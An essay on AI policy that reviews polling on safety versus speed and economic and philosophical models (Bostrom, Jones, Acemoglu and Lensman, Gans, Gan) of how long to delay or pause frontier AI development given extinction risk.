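People can think AI is moving too fast without being willing to give anything up to slow it down. When Gallup asked adults about that tradeoff in 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead to China. Voters do care about that lead, since a majority in an earlier survey by the same firm wanted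 the US to keep it.

In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80% said AI regulation should prioritize "protecting public interests" and 19% said "promoting innovation" (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The wording is rather lopsided, because hardly anyone opposes the public interest, and a supporter of faster medical research might well think such research serves that interest.

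AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll on a choice closer to the one governments face. In June the institute asked 1,007 likely voters, from online panels that people choose to join, whether the government should "focus more on AI opportunity" or "focus more on AI safety review". Opportunity meant avoiding new review requirements and helping American companies develop AI quickly. Safety review meant checking advanced models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Safety review led by 69% to 19%. But the question mentioned specific dangers and no specific benefits. The result might be closer if the question set safety review against earlier cancer treatments.

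The same poll shows how much an answer can depend on the alternative, as AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) explains:

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation of AI models | 78% | 8% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation of AI models | 63% | 17% |
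| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

A campaigner could truthfully report either that 63% of voters preferred a ban or that only 21% did. The sensible reading is that most voters want rules and would accept a ban if the only alternative were no rules. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) similarly reports that Americans in a September CBS News poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

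Mentioning China also changes people's opinions. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after people considered the threat of Chinese leadership in AI, but 50% still preferred limits.

These polls mostly concern AI development and provide little information about views on diffusion or downstream applications. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, the only area of optimism The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Someone could easily hold both views and want slower frontier development along with faster drug approval.

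### Concern doesn't put a bill on the agenda

Large majorities in favor of AI safety may have little effect on what legislatures do first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A politician who ignored AI would therefore lose few votes over it, whatever voters said when pollsters asked about it.

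Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that officials and organised interests have more say over an issue when the public ranks it low. They want to mobilise people against AI's risks, so they tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

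If that pattern holds, concern about present harms could do more to get AI onto the agenda than warnings about extinction. But it might not produce rules against catastrophe, because a legislature that takes up AI over children's chatbots could pass a law on those and do nothing further.

### Measuring the tradeoff in government

To test whether a legislature's attention to one side takes attention from the other, researchers could count hearings, staff hours and floor time before and after an event that raised interest in only one side. They would need separate counts for AI's benefits, its present harms, its catastrophic risks and everything unrelated to AI. Jones and Baumgartner used large datasets of this kind to study attention in the US government as a whole.

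Suppose a committee holds 60 hearings a year, with 6 on AI's benefits, 2 on its risks and 52 on other subjects. The year after an AI-assisted cyberattack, it again holds 60, but 8 are on risks. If hearings on benefits fall from 6 to 1, the added hearings on risks have mostly replaced hearings on benefits. If there are still 6 on benefits and hearings on other subjects fall to 46, AI as a whole is getting more attention. Comparing the committee with similar ones that had no reason to respond to the attack would help rule out other explanations for the change, such as an election.

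Hearings are a crude measure of attention, because some are held mainly for publicity. Researchers would also have to check which bills reached a vote, and whether the legislators and aides who negotiated them had dropped other AI work.

Ministries could check staff records to see whether a new AI testing team was hired from industry or drawn from existing work on AI adoption, for example by taking the only engineers who were helping hospitals use AI. A ministry could also give extra specialists for risk work to some randomly chosen departments and see whether those departments' work on AI adoption slowed down. If it slowed down despite the extra staff, the shortage would probably be in managers' time, and hiring more specialists wouldn't fix it.

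## How much risk are AI's benefits worth?

Even a legislature with plenty of time and staff would have to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for AI's benefits. The choice is hardest for superintelligence, because the same system might cure most diseases or kill everyone. Waiting could make it safer, but people it might have cured would die in the meantime. In models of this tradeoff, the acceptable risk ranges from about 2% to 97%, depending mainly on how much longer AI would let people live.

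### What a day of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make existential risk an academic subject, but his recent work on timing mostly favours moving quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will certainly die fairly soon without the operation. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which other writers have used. The patient can wait for a better surgeon but might die first.

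The argument against delay is that if every later cure arrives a day late, there will be about one extra day's worth of deaths before the cures reach people. A day's delay wouldn't deprive 170,000 people of a cure that same day, because new treatments take years to develop and distribute.

The same figure allows a rough comparison between the harm of delay and the risk of extinction. In a population of 8.2 billion, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Ordinary causes kill that many people in about 16 months. So if superintelligence would end ordinary deaths, a 16-month delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point to save lives overall.

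That calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. The impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future, and it leads to a very different answer about how much risk AI's benefits are worth.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes the average person has about 40 years left to live. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

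If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of survival, 1 − x, must be more than about 3%, so x can be as high as about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because it cured many diseases but couldn't stop ageing, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be one third. That is still a huge risk, but the limit would rule out a launch for anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill us.

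People may also care less about distant years. If each year counts for 3% less than the year before, Bostrom's equations give a limit of about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years.

Ordinary caution about gambling with one's life lowers the limit much less. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. He accounts for this with an estimate from health economics, in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin flip but, if they didn't discount later years, would still accept a 93% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years. I doubt many people would, and the estimate comes from studies of ordinary lifespans, so it may not apply to one this long.

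### How long to wait

A launch can also wait while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's timing model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before the launch (one in 40), and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed share each year. The best time to wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of launching today, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the result is negative, it's best to launch immediately.

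As an illustration, suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a fifth each year:

| Years of waiting | Chance of living to see the launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 16% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 95.1% | 12.8% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 10.2% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 90.4% | 8.2% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 6.6% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 77.6% | 2.1% | 76.0% |

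It is best to wait about three years. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the risk is above roughly 11%. At that level, a year of safety work lowers the risk by about 2.2 percentage points, and ordinary deaths during the year lower people's chance of a long life by about the same amount.

For people alive today, a small error in the launch date hardly matters, because waiting anywhere from one to seven years is better than launching immediately. But the risk of extinction falls from 16% to about 4% over those years, so even a weak preference for humanity's survival would favour launching near the end of that range.

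In the model, launching early is best when safety research progresses very slowly or very quickly. If a 20% risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting a year would reduce it to 19.8%, which isn't worth a 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime, so it is best to launch at once. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If it falls by 99% a year, the best wait is under ten months, because hardly any risk is left by then.

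But the 2.5% death rate is too high for the next few years. Among 8.2 billion people, it would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 Bostrom starts with. Most people alive now are young or middle-aged and face most of their risk of dying decades from now, but a constant rate moves many of those deaths earlier. With the actual rate of about 0.76% a year, the best wait in the example rises from three years to about eight, and the risk at launch falls to about 3%. The 97% limit stays the same because it depends only on life expectancy.

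The best wait can also change enormously with assumptions about what makes a life valuable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year:

| How people value future years | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | None |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 29 years |
| The same, but life after the launch is twice as good | None |
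| The same again, with some caution about gambling | 4.4 years |

All four are reasonable ways to value a life, so a government would have to answer difficult philosophical questions before it could use this model to choose a launch date.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes possible, followed by diminishing returns. AGI means AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. Until it exists, he reasons, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. After that, they can test the real system and use it to help with their research.

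In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now and the risk starts at 20%. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. In the model, the best time to launch is after the first 1.3 years, when the risk has dropped to about 10%. If AGI is five years away but developers could somehow build it immediately, the best choice in the model is to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

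Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then slow down before they deploy it widely.

The advice depends on the burst of progress, and nobody has measured the rates it assumes. It also requires someone to stop when the temptation to continue is greatest. Bostrom says the leading developer is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals. A four-month pause would lower the risk in his scenario from 20% to about 14%, nearly two-thirds of the reduction from the full 1.3-year pause, but a company might have to use up its whole lead. If developers hurried towards AGI and then couldn't pause, they would face the danger without the added safety a pause was meant to provide.

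A fixed pause also doesn't adjust to what researchers learn during it. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, but tests gradually show whether it is terrible or tolerable. Developers do best to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, so testing helps only if a bad result would stop the launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2.

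### Can greater wealth justify the risk?

Longer lives are only one possible benefit of AI, and governments talk more often about economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Charles Jones examines how much extinction risk such growth could justify. He later estimated how much to spend on reducing that risk.

In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year people use it. A year of life is worth about six years of consumption to the average American today. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive is worth more dollars. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because a 1% chance of extinction then cancels out the benefit of 10% growth.

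How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Under logarithmic (log) utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the model then implies that people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and expose them to a total extinction risk of about 33%. If the yearly risk were 2%, they should never turn it on. Because one percentage point of yearly risk changes the result this much, the model can't give much practical guidance.

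If each doubling of income is worth half as much as the last, people should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%. If each is worth a quarter as much as the last, they should stop after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2%.

Jones's second model has a single extinction risk at the moment people adopt the AI. The highest risk worth accepting is:

| Value of each doubling of income | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited wealth immediately | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
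|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last (near-log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the second row, even unlimited wealth would make life only about a sixth better than it is for the average American today. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that improvement anyway, so unlimited wealth is worth only a 7% risk. Jones finds the log results for unlimited wealth unappealing, because with fully logarithmic utility people should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

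Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones gives later years slightly less weight, so the doubled lifespan is worth about a third more than the original. A 75% chance of the longer lifespan is then about as good as keeping the original for certain, so longer lives alone justify a risk of about 25%. The extra wealth adds only a few percentage points.

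AI researchers typically estimate a risk of 5% or 10%. That is too much to accept for faster growth unless utility is close to logarithmic, but it would be acceptable in return for doubling everyone's lifespan. The case for taking large risks with frontier AI therefore depends on medicine, and a government that mostly wants higher productivity has little reason to take them.

However, Jones compares adopting the AI with never adopting it. He acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow pauses. A 2025 correction to the code revealed more cases in which a pause is worthwhile.

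### Counting people who haven't been born

On the impersonal view, the loss from extinction includes everyone who might have lived later. If humanity survives, it could last for billions of years and spread far beyond Earth, and delay wastes only part of the future that extinction would destroy. Bostrom notes that his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed how this can justify very long delays. *Astronomical Waste* estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since the future could last more than a billion years and 1% of a billion is 10 million. On the person-affecting view, the same reduction was worth a delay of about 16 months.

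In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes a later estimate by Bostrom, from a 2013 paper, that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in about 19 months, so by this estimate such a cut would justify a delay of that length.

The impersonal view doesn't recommend waiting forever, because something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that superintelligence would remove it. In the earlier example, where the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, it would be best to wait about 17 years and launch when the risk was just under 0.5%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that risks of a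 few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even larger risks.

Both views have conclusions that are hard to accept. The impersonal view could require billions of living people to give up a cure for the sake of people who may never exist, based on a guess about the next billion years. Under the person-affecting view, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, even though humanity would recover from the second. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and we might not be here if they had.

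Most people probably hold a view somewhere in between, and a little concern for the future is enough to change the answer. In the example, waiting ten years instead of three would reduce the life expectancy of people alive now by less than a tenth but cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%.

Jones found one case in which caring more about the future makes people more willing to gamble. If AI halves the death rate and people barely discount the future, the people in his model accept risks above 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. But this again assumes that without the gamble, no one would ever get these longer lives. If future generations could have the same long lives after a short delay, they would have no reason to want the gamble.

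### Nobody asked the patient

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even though only the patient dies if the operation goes wrong, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill everyone who had said no. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

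He also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He thinks they would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. They care about their children, future generations and the world continuing, and a count of their own healthy years leaves most of that out.

Bostrom answered similar criticism from a reader in the discussion of his paper. He said that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the tradeoffs, and that people can study the consequences of a launch separately from the question of who should decide on it. He agreed that people's concern for their children favours a later launch, but noted that their concern for their parents favours an earlier one. He also suggested that AI might help people live in a world they understand by explaining things better.

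The first answer is correct but incomplete. Calculating life expectancy doesn't imply that anyone may act on the result without other people's consent. But consent also affects how good the outcome is, because many people think it is much worse to be killed by someone else's gamble than to die of old age. The model treats the two deaths as equal if they take away the same number of years. People who are dying might reply that nobody asked them about a delay either, and a vote could at least take account of both groups.

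Häggström also complains that the paper contains a "deniability clause", because leaving the impersonal view for later work lets Bostrom make a case for speed and then say that he never recommended it. Bostrom did say that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible overall view, and thinks it's worth working out what each part implies. He also writes in the paper that the models don't support any particular policy on their own, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving AI work into secret military programmes.

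That is a fair defence of the research. But when the reader predicted that people would quote the paper loosely as an argument for acceleration, Bostrom agreed this was plausible. Anyone who cites the 97% figure in a policy debate should say that it leaves out future generations.

### Who would get the extra years?

An average can also hide who wins and who loses. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. In the example with a 20% risk, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year should want to launch immediately. A healthy 20-year-old, who has almost no chance of dying soon, should want to wait more than 15 years.

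Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. An opposing view is that everyone deserves about 70 good years and that years beyond that matter much less. On that view, the young have the most to lose, so the launch should come later. He thinks this view comes from the poor health of old people today and wouldn't apply if medicine could make them young again.

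All of this assumes that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years. A risk of up to 77% would still be acceptable under the formula, even though nine people in ten would face that risk without benefiting.

The poor would gain the most from longer lives only if someone made sure the treatments reached them. Companies already neglect diseases whose victims can't pay, and Bostrom explicitly leaves aside most questions about who would benefit. A government that cites the harm of delay should therefore have a plan for distributing the treatments before it accepts any extra risk on everyone's behalf.

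### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery analogy works best if there is no other treatment. But medicine is improving anyway, and existing or more specialised AI models could speed up that progress without the dangers of superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would change his results. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, since most people alive now could expect to live that long.

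He also tests what happens if the death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as AGI becomes possible. With AGI available now and a 50% risk, the best pause in one scenario rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%, it rises to about 15 years. The best pause is still finite because he assumes that superintelligence would also make life better.

However, he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in a paper about when to take the risk. He does suggest that AI short of AGI is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. That is reasonable for the next few years, but much less so for a delay of two or three decades.

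Faster trials and cheaper distribution would therefore mean that fewer people die during each year that superintelligence is delayed, so taking more time to develop it would do less harm.

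## Does slower development buy safety, and what does it cost?

Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it to find out what might go wrong or to prevent it. In his timing model, Bostrom simply assumes that the risk falls each year. Economists have modeled why it might fall, and they disagree about whether waiting is a good way to learn which harms are real.

### Waiting to see what goes wrong

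In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. This is a question about diffusion more than frontier development. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, it causes more damage the more capable it is, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

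People in this model learn about the danger just by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. The example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

Sectors should therefore adopt gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement slows adoption because it also makes a disaster worse, and because a short delay matters little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt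 sooner.

These delays are very long partly because the old and new technologies start out equally good in the example, so switching brings no gain at first. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, even the safest sector waits about 18 years to adopt it, and the most dangerous one waits about 43. If the new technology were already 50% better at the start, the safest sector would adopt it immediately and the most dangerous one after about 29 years. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, and their argument supports some delay much better than it supports a delay of 40 years.

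Without regulation, firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A different tax for each sector would fix this, but a regulator may not know enough to set them all. A simpler rule would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it had a better record, and let firms in other sectors decide whether to adopt it.

### Learning by using AI

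In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans often reaches the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. He assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology and that wider use makes discovery more likely, so a regulator who waits learns nothing about the harms.

Suppose an AI tool would bring benefits worth $1 billion a year but has a 35% chance of also doing $3 billion of damage a year. On average it would lose $50 million a year, so nobody should use it unless they can learn more. Over two years, and without discounting the second, Gans's model gives these results:

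| How people discover the harm | Can they stop using the tool? | Best choice in the first year | Expected gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | Yes | Use it everywhere | $600 million |
| Only by using it | No | Use it in just under half of the possible places | $100 million |
| By testing it in a laboratory | Either | Wait | $650 million |

If people can stop using the tool, it is worth losing an average of $50 million in the first year to find out whether it's harmful, because there is a 65% chance that it's harmless and they will gain $1 billion in the second year. If they can't stop, they should start with a smaller trial, which limits the damage but might miss the problem. If a laboratory can settle the question within a year, they have no reason to lose the $50 million.

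Each assumption is right about some of AI's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, because testers can measure how well a model breaks into computers before its developer releases it. Gans replies that researchers in a laboratory find only a technology's direct effects and can miss what happens once people change their behaviour. Researchers had to put AI tutors in real classrooms, for example, to discover that most students ignored them.

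Gans's advice suits harms that people can notice and undo. He is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. But the first clear sign that people were losing control of AI might come too late for anyone to act on it. A government could therefore push existing models into schools and offices, partly to see what goes wrong, while holding back a new frontier model until testers have examined it.

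### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Regulators will learn both by waiting and by watching people use AI, and companies will usually know more than regulators do. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose a rule for these conditions. The regulator first works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows. It then makes that pace a legal maximum, leaving companies free to go slower, and revises it as evidence comes in.

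The rule works because companies in the model want the technology at least as much as society does, since they suffer less of the harm or keep more of the gain. If one of them holds back, it has probably seen a warning that the regulator hasn't, and everyone benefits from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees a better worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what companies know or exactly what they want.

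They also prove that, among rules with that guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. By contrast, a regulator who promised a five-year pause would want to break that promise after finding in one year that the technology was safe.

The proof assumes that the regulator can measure how far a company has scaled up its technology and can enforce the limit. It doesn't specify what the limit should be, which depends on how much people are likely to learn and, in an extension of the model, on how quickly they can develop protections.

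### Some risks grow while people wait

Slowing down can also make people less safe. For example, a virus might escape from a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses in any month the laboratory stays open, so this danger grows with time. Creating a new strain adds a separate danger, no matter how long the researchers waited before doing it.

Economists call the danger that builds up over time state risk, and the danger that comes with each advance transition risk. Transition risk disappears once the new technology is established, as Goff (2025) explains. Suppose AI has to pass through ten stages, each with a state risk of 0.5% a month and a transition risk of 2%. Simply adding up the risks, which slightly overstates the chance of a catastrophe, gives:

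| Pace | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month per stage | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Two months per stage, with no safety work | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Two months per stage, with safety work that halves both risks | 5% | 10% | 15% |

Going half as fast doubles the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged, because all ten advances still happen. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if researchers use the extra months to make the stages less dangerous.

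In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that faster growth is often safer. Stopping development doesn't remove the risk from dangerous technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. Faster development shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology and brings protective technologies sooner. It also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more income for safety. Risk might therefore rise with wealth for a while and then fall, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

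In a 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that acceleration typically raises long-run risk only if policy fails badly or if acceleration adds danger directly, as it would if hurried experiments were riskier than the same experiments done slowly. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that faster growth raises transition risk if doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the danger at any moment. In that case, growth can be too fast, though some growth is still safer than none.

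That exception may well apply to frontier AI, because a company in a hurry has less time to test each model. The argument is also about speeding up all technologies, including protective ones, whereas a race to build better models mostly speeds up capabilities. Even Anthropic estimates that only about 6% of its AI research compute goes to safety. So this is a good argument against halting technological progress in general, but a weak one against slowing frontier AI while safety and vaccine research continue.

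### What a year of safety research might achieve

Gan models what a slowdown could achieve if safety research is reasonably productive. At full speed, a frontier company gives 45% of its compute to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. It starts with AI that can automate software engineering, and within 18 months it has AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. In this scenario, there is a 75% chance that people lose control of AI along the way.

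The 75% is a judgment by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who used it in a worked example. Gan adopts it to see what it would imply, and notes that other estimates are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and AI researchers' typical estimate is 5% to 10%.

A regulator in the model wants to make two promises. The first is a ceiling on danger, under which the hazard must never exceed about 5% a month. The second is a deadline: no advance may come more than 12 months late, because a rival could then overtake. A short calculation shows whether the regulator can keep both:

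1. With no safety knowledge, just having the final model in use would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows.
2. Dividing the hazard by 57 means halving it almost six times.
3. With all of the company's compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months.
4. It has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 that the deadline allows.

There is some time to spare, but not a lot. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed in the model (17.2 divided by 30), no policy could keep both promises.

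The company can't spend all 30 months on safety, because it also has to build the models. Gan proposes that it spend the first year only on safety research. Compute doubles every six months, so by the end of that year the company has four times as much. It can then follow its original schedule for capability research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and put the other 87.5% into safety research.

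This plan meets both promises even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% for full-speed development under the original assumptions. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

That 13% loss would be much harder to bear than it sounds, because customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is modest only because AI services would be so much more valuable afterwards. It's hard to imagine any government imposing such a delay. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of preparation would give the same 8% risk with a five-year loss of 4.1%, but customers would still lose about half of the first two years' value.

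The weak point is again that no one has measured how productive safety research is. Gan infers it from another of the forecasters' judgments, that strict risk limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The model therefore shows how much time people would need if the forecasters are right about how well safety research works, but it can't be evidence that the research works.

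A slowdown can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. Gan tests a rule that holds capability research to 7.7% of compute, which lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous models for longer.

The timing of a pause matters too. A year-long pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, because early models aren't very dangerous to have around and what researchers learn from them makes every later model safer. Pausing after about month 17 raises the risk, because the current model is already very dangerous and most of the danger from further advances has passed.

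A later pause, which Bostrom prefers, is better in Gan's model if stronger AI models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date. The best pause then starts around month nine, but choosing that date lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%.

Companies could get some of this safety without slowing down. In a companion paper, Gan considers moving compute from customers to safety research while leaving the schedule for new capabilities unchanged. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but customers lose services worth about two average months of the dangerous period. A government that refused to give up any of its lead over a rival could still require this shift.

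### What happens if rivals keep going?

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* summarises the usual objection to slowing down as "if we don't build it, then they will". Among companies in one country, this is a good argument for a law instead of voluntary restraint. In Gan's racing model, three competing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months. A rule binding all three, set in their joint interest, would extend it to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If one lab adopted that pace alone, its rivals would slow down only part of the way, and the risk would fall much less.

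*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that competition can make companies act against their own interests. Each company in the model divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. Above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, presumably because a company that drops out can't stop the others and would still face the danger they create. The paper finds that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer would help in some circumstances.

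Gan finds that AI labs would slow down without a speed limit if they all published their discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so all of them would move at the pace a common limit would set. But foreign rivals could also read the discoveries, which makes this a risky solution for a country worried about China.

No government can impose a common rule on both the US and China. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If American companies stopped improving their models, China would need about a year to catch up, perhaps because it has less computing power. The common rule would add 51 months to the dangerous period, so the US couldn't follow it for long unless China slowed down too.

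However, a shorter pause could still be worth having. Gan's formula gives these results for a pause at the start of the dangerous period, with the freed compute going to safety research:

| Length of pause | Risk if full speed means 75% | Risk if full speed means 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 10% |
| 4 months | 49% | 5% |
| 8 months | 28% | 2% |
| 12 months | 15% | 1% |

The first four months achieve the most. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, eight months achieve about as much as the table shows for four.

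The pause also delays cures. Suppose that losing control of AI would mean extinction, and that the pause would delay every cure by four months. About as many people ordinarily die in four months as would be expected to die from a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk. With a starting risk of 10%, the pause would save about 20 times as many lives as the delay would lose, even counting only people alive today. It would still save more lives than it lost if safety research were far less productive than Gan assumes.

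A pause could backfire if it let a less careful country take the lead. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from American AI from 20% to 10%, but the risk would be 30% if China overtook. The pause would then lower the total risk if the chance of it handing China the lead was below 50%. Someone who also feared how China's government would use powerful AI, even if it could fully control that AI, would accept only a smaller chance.

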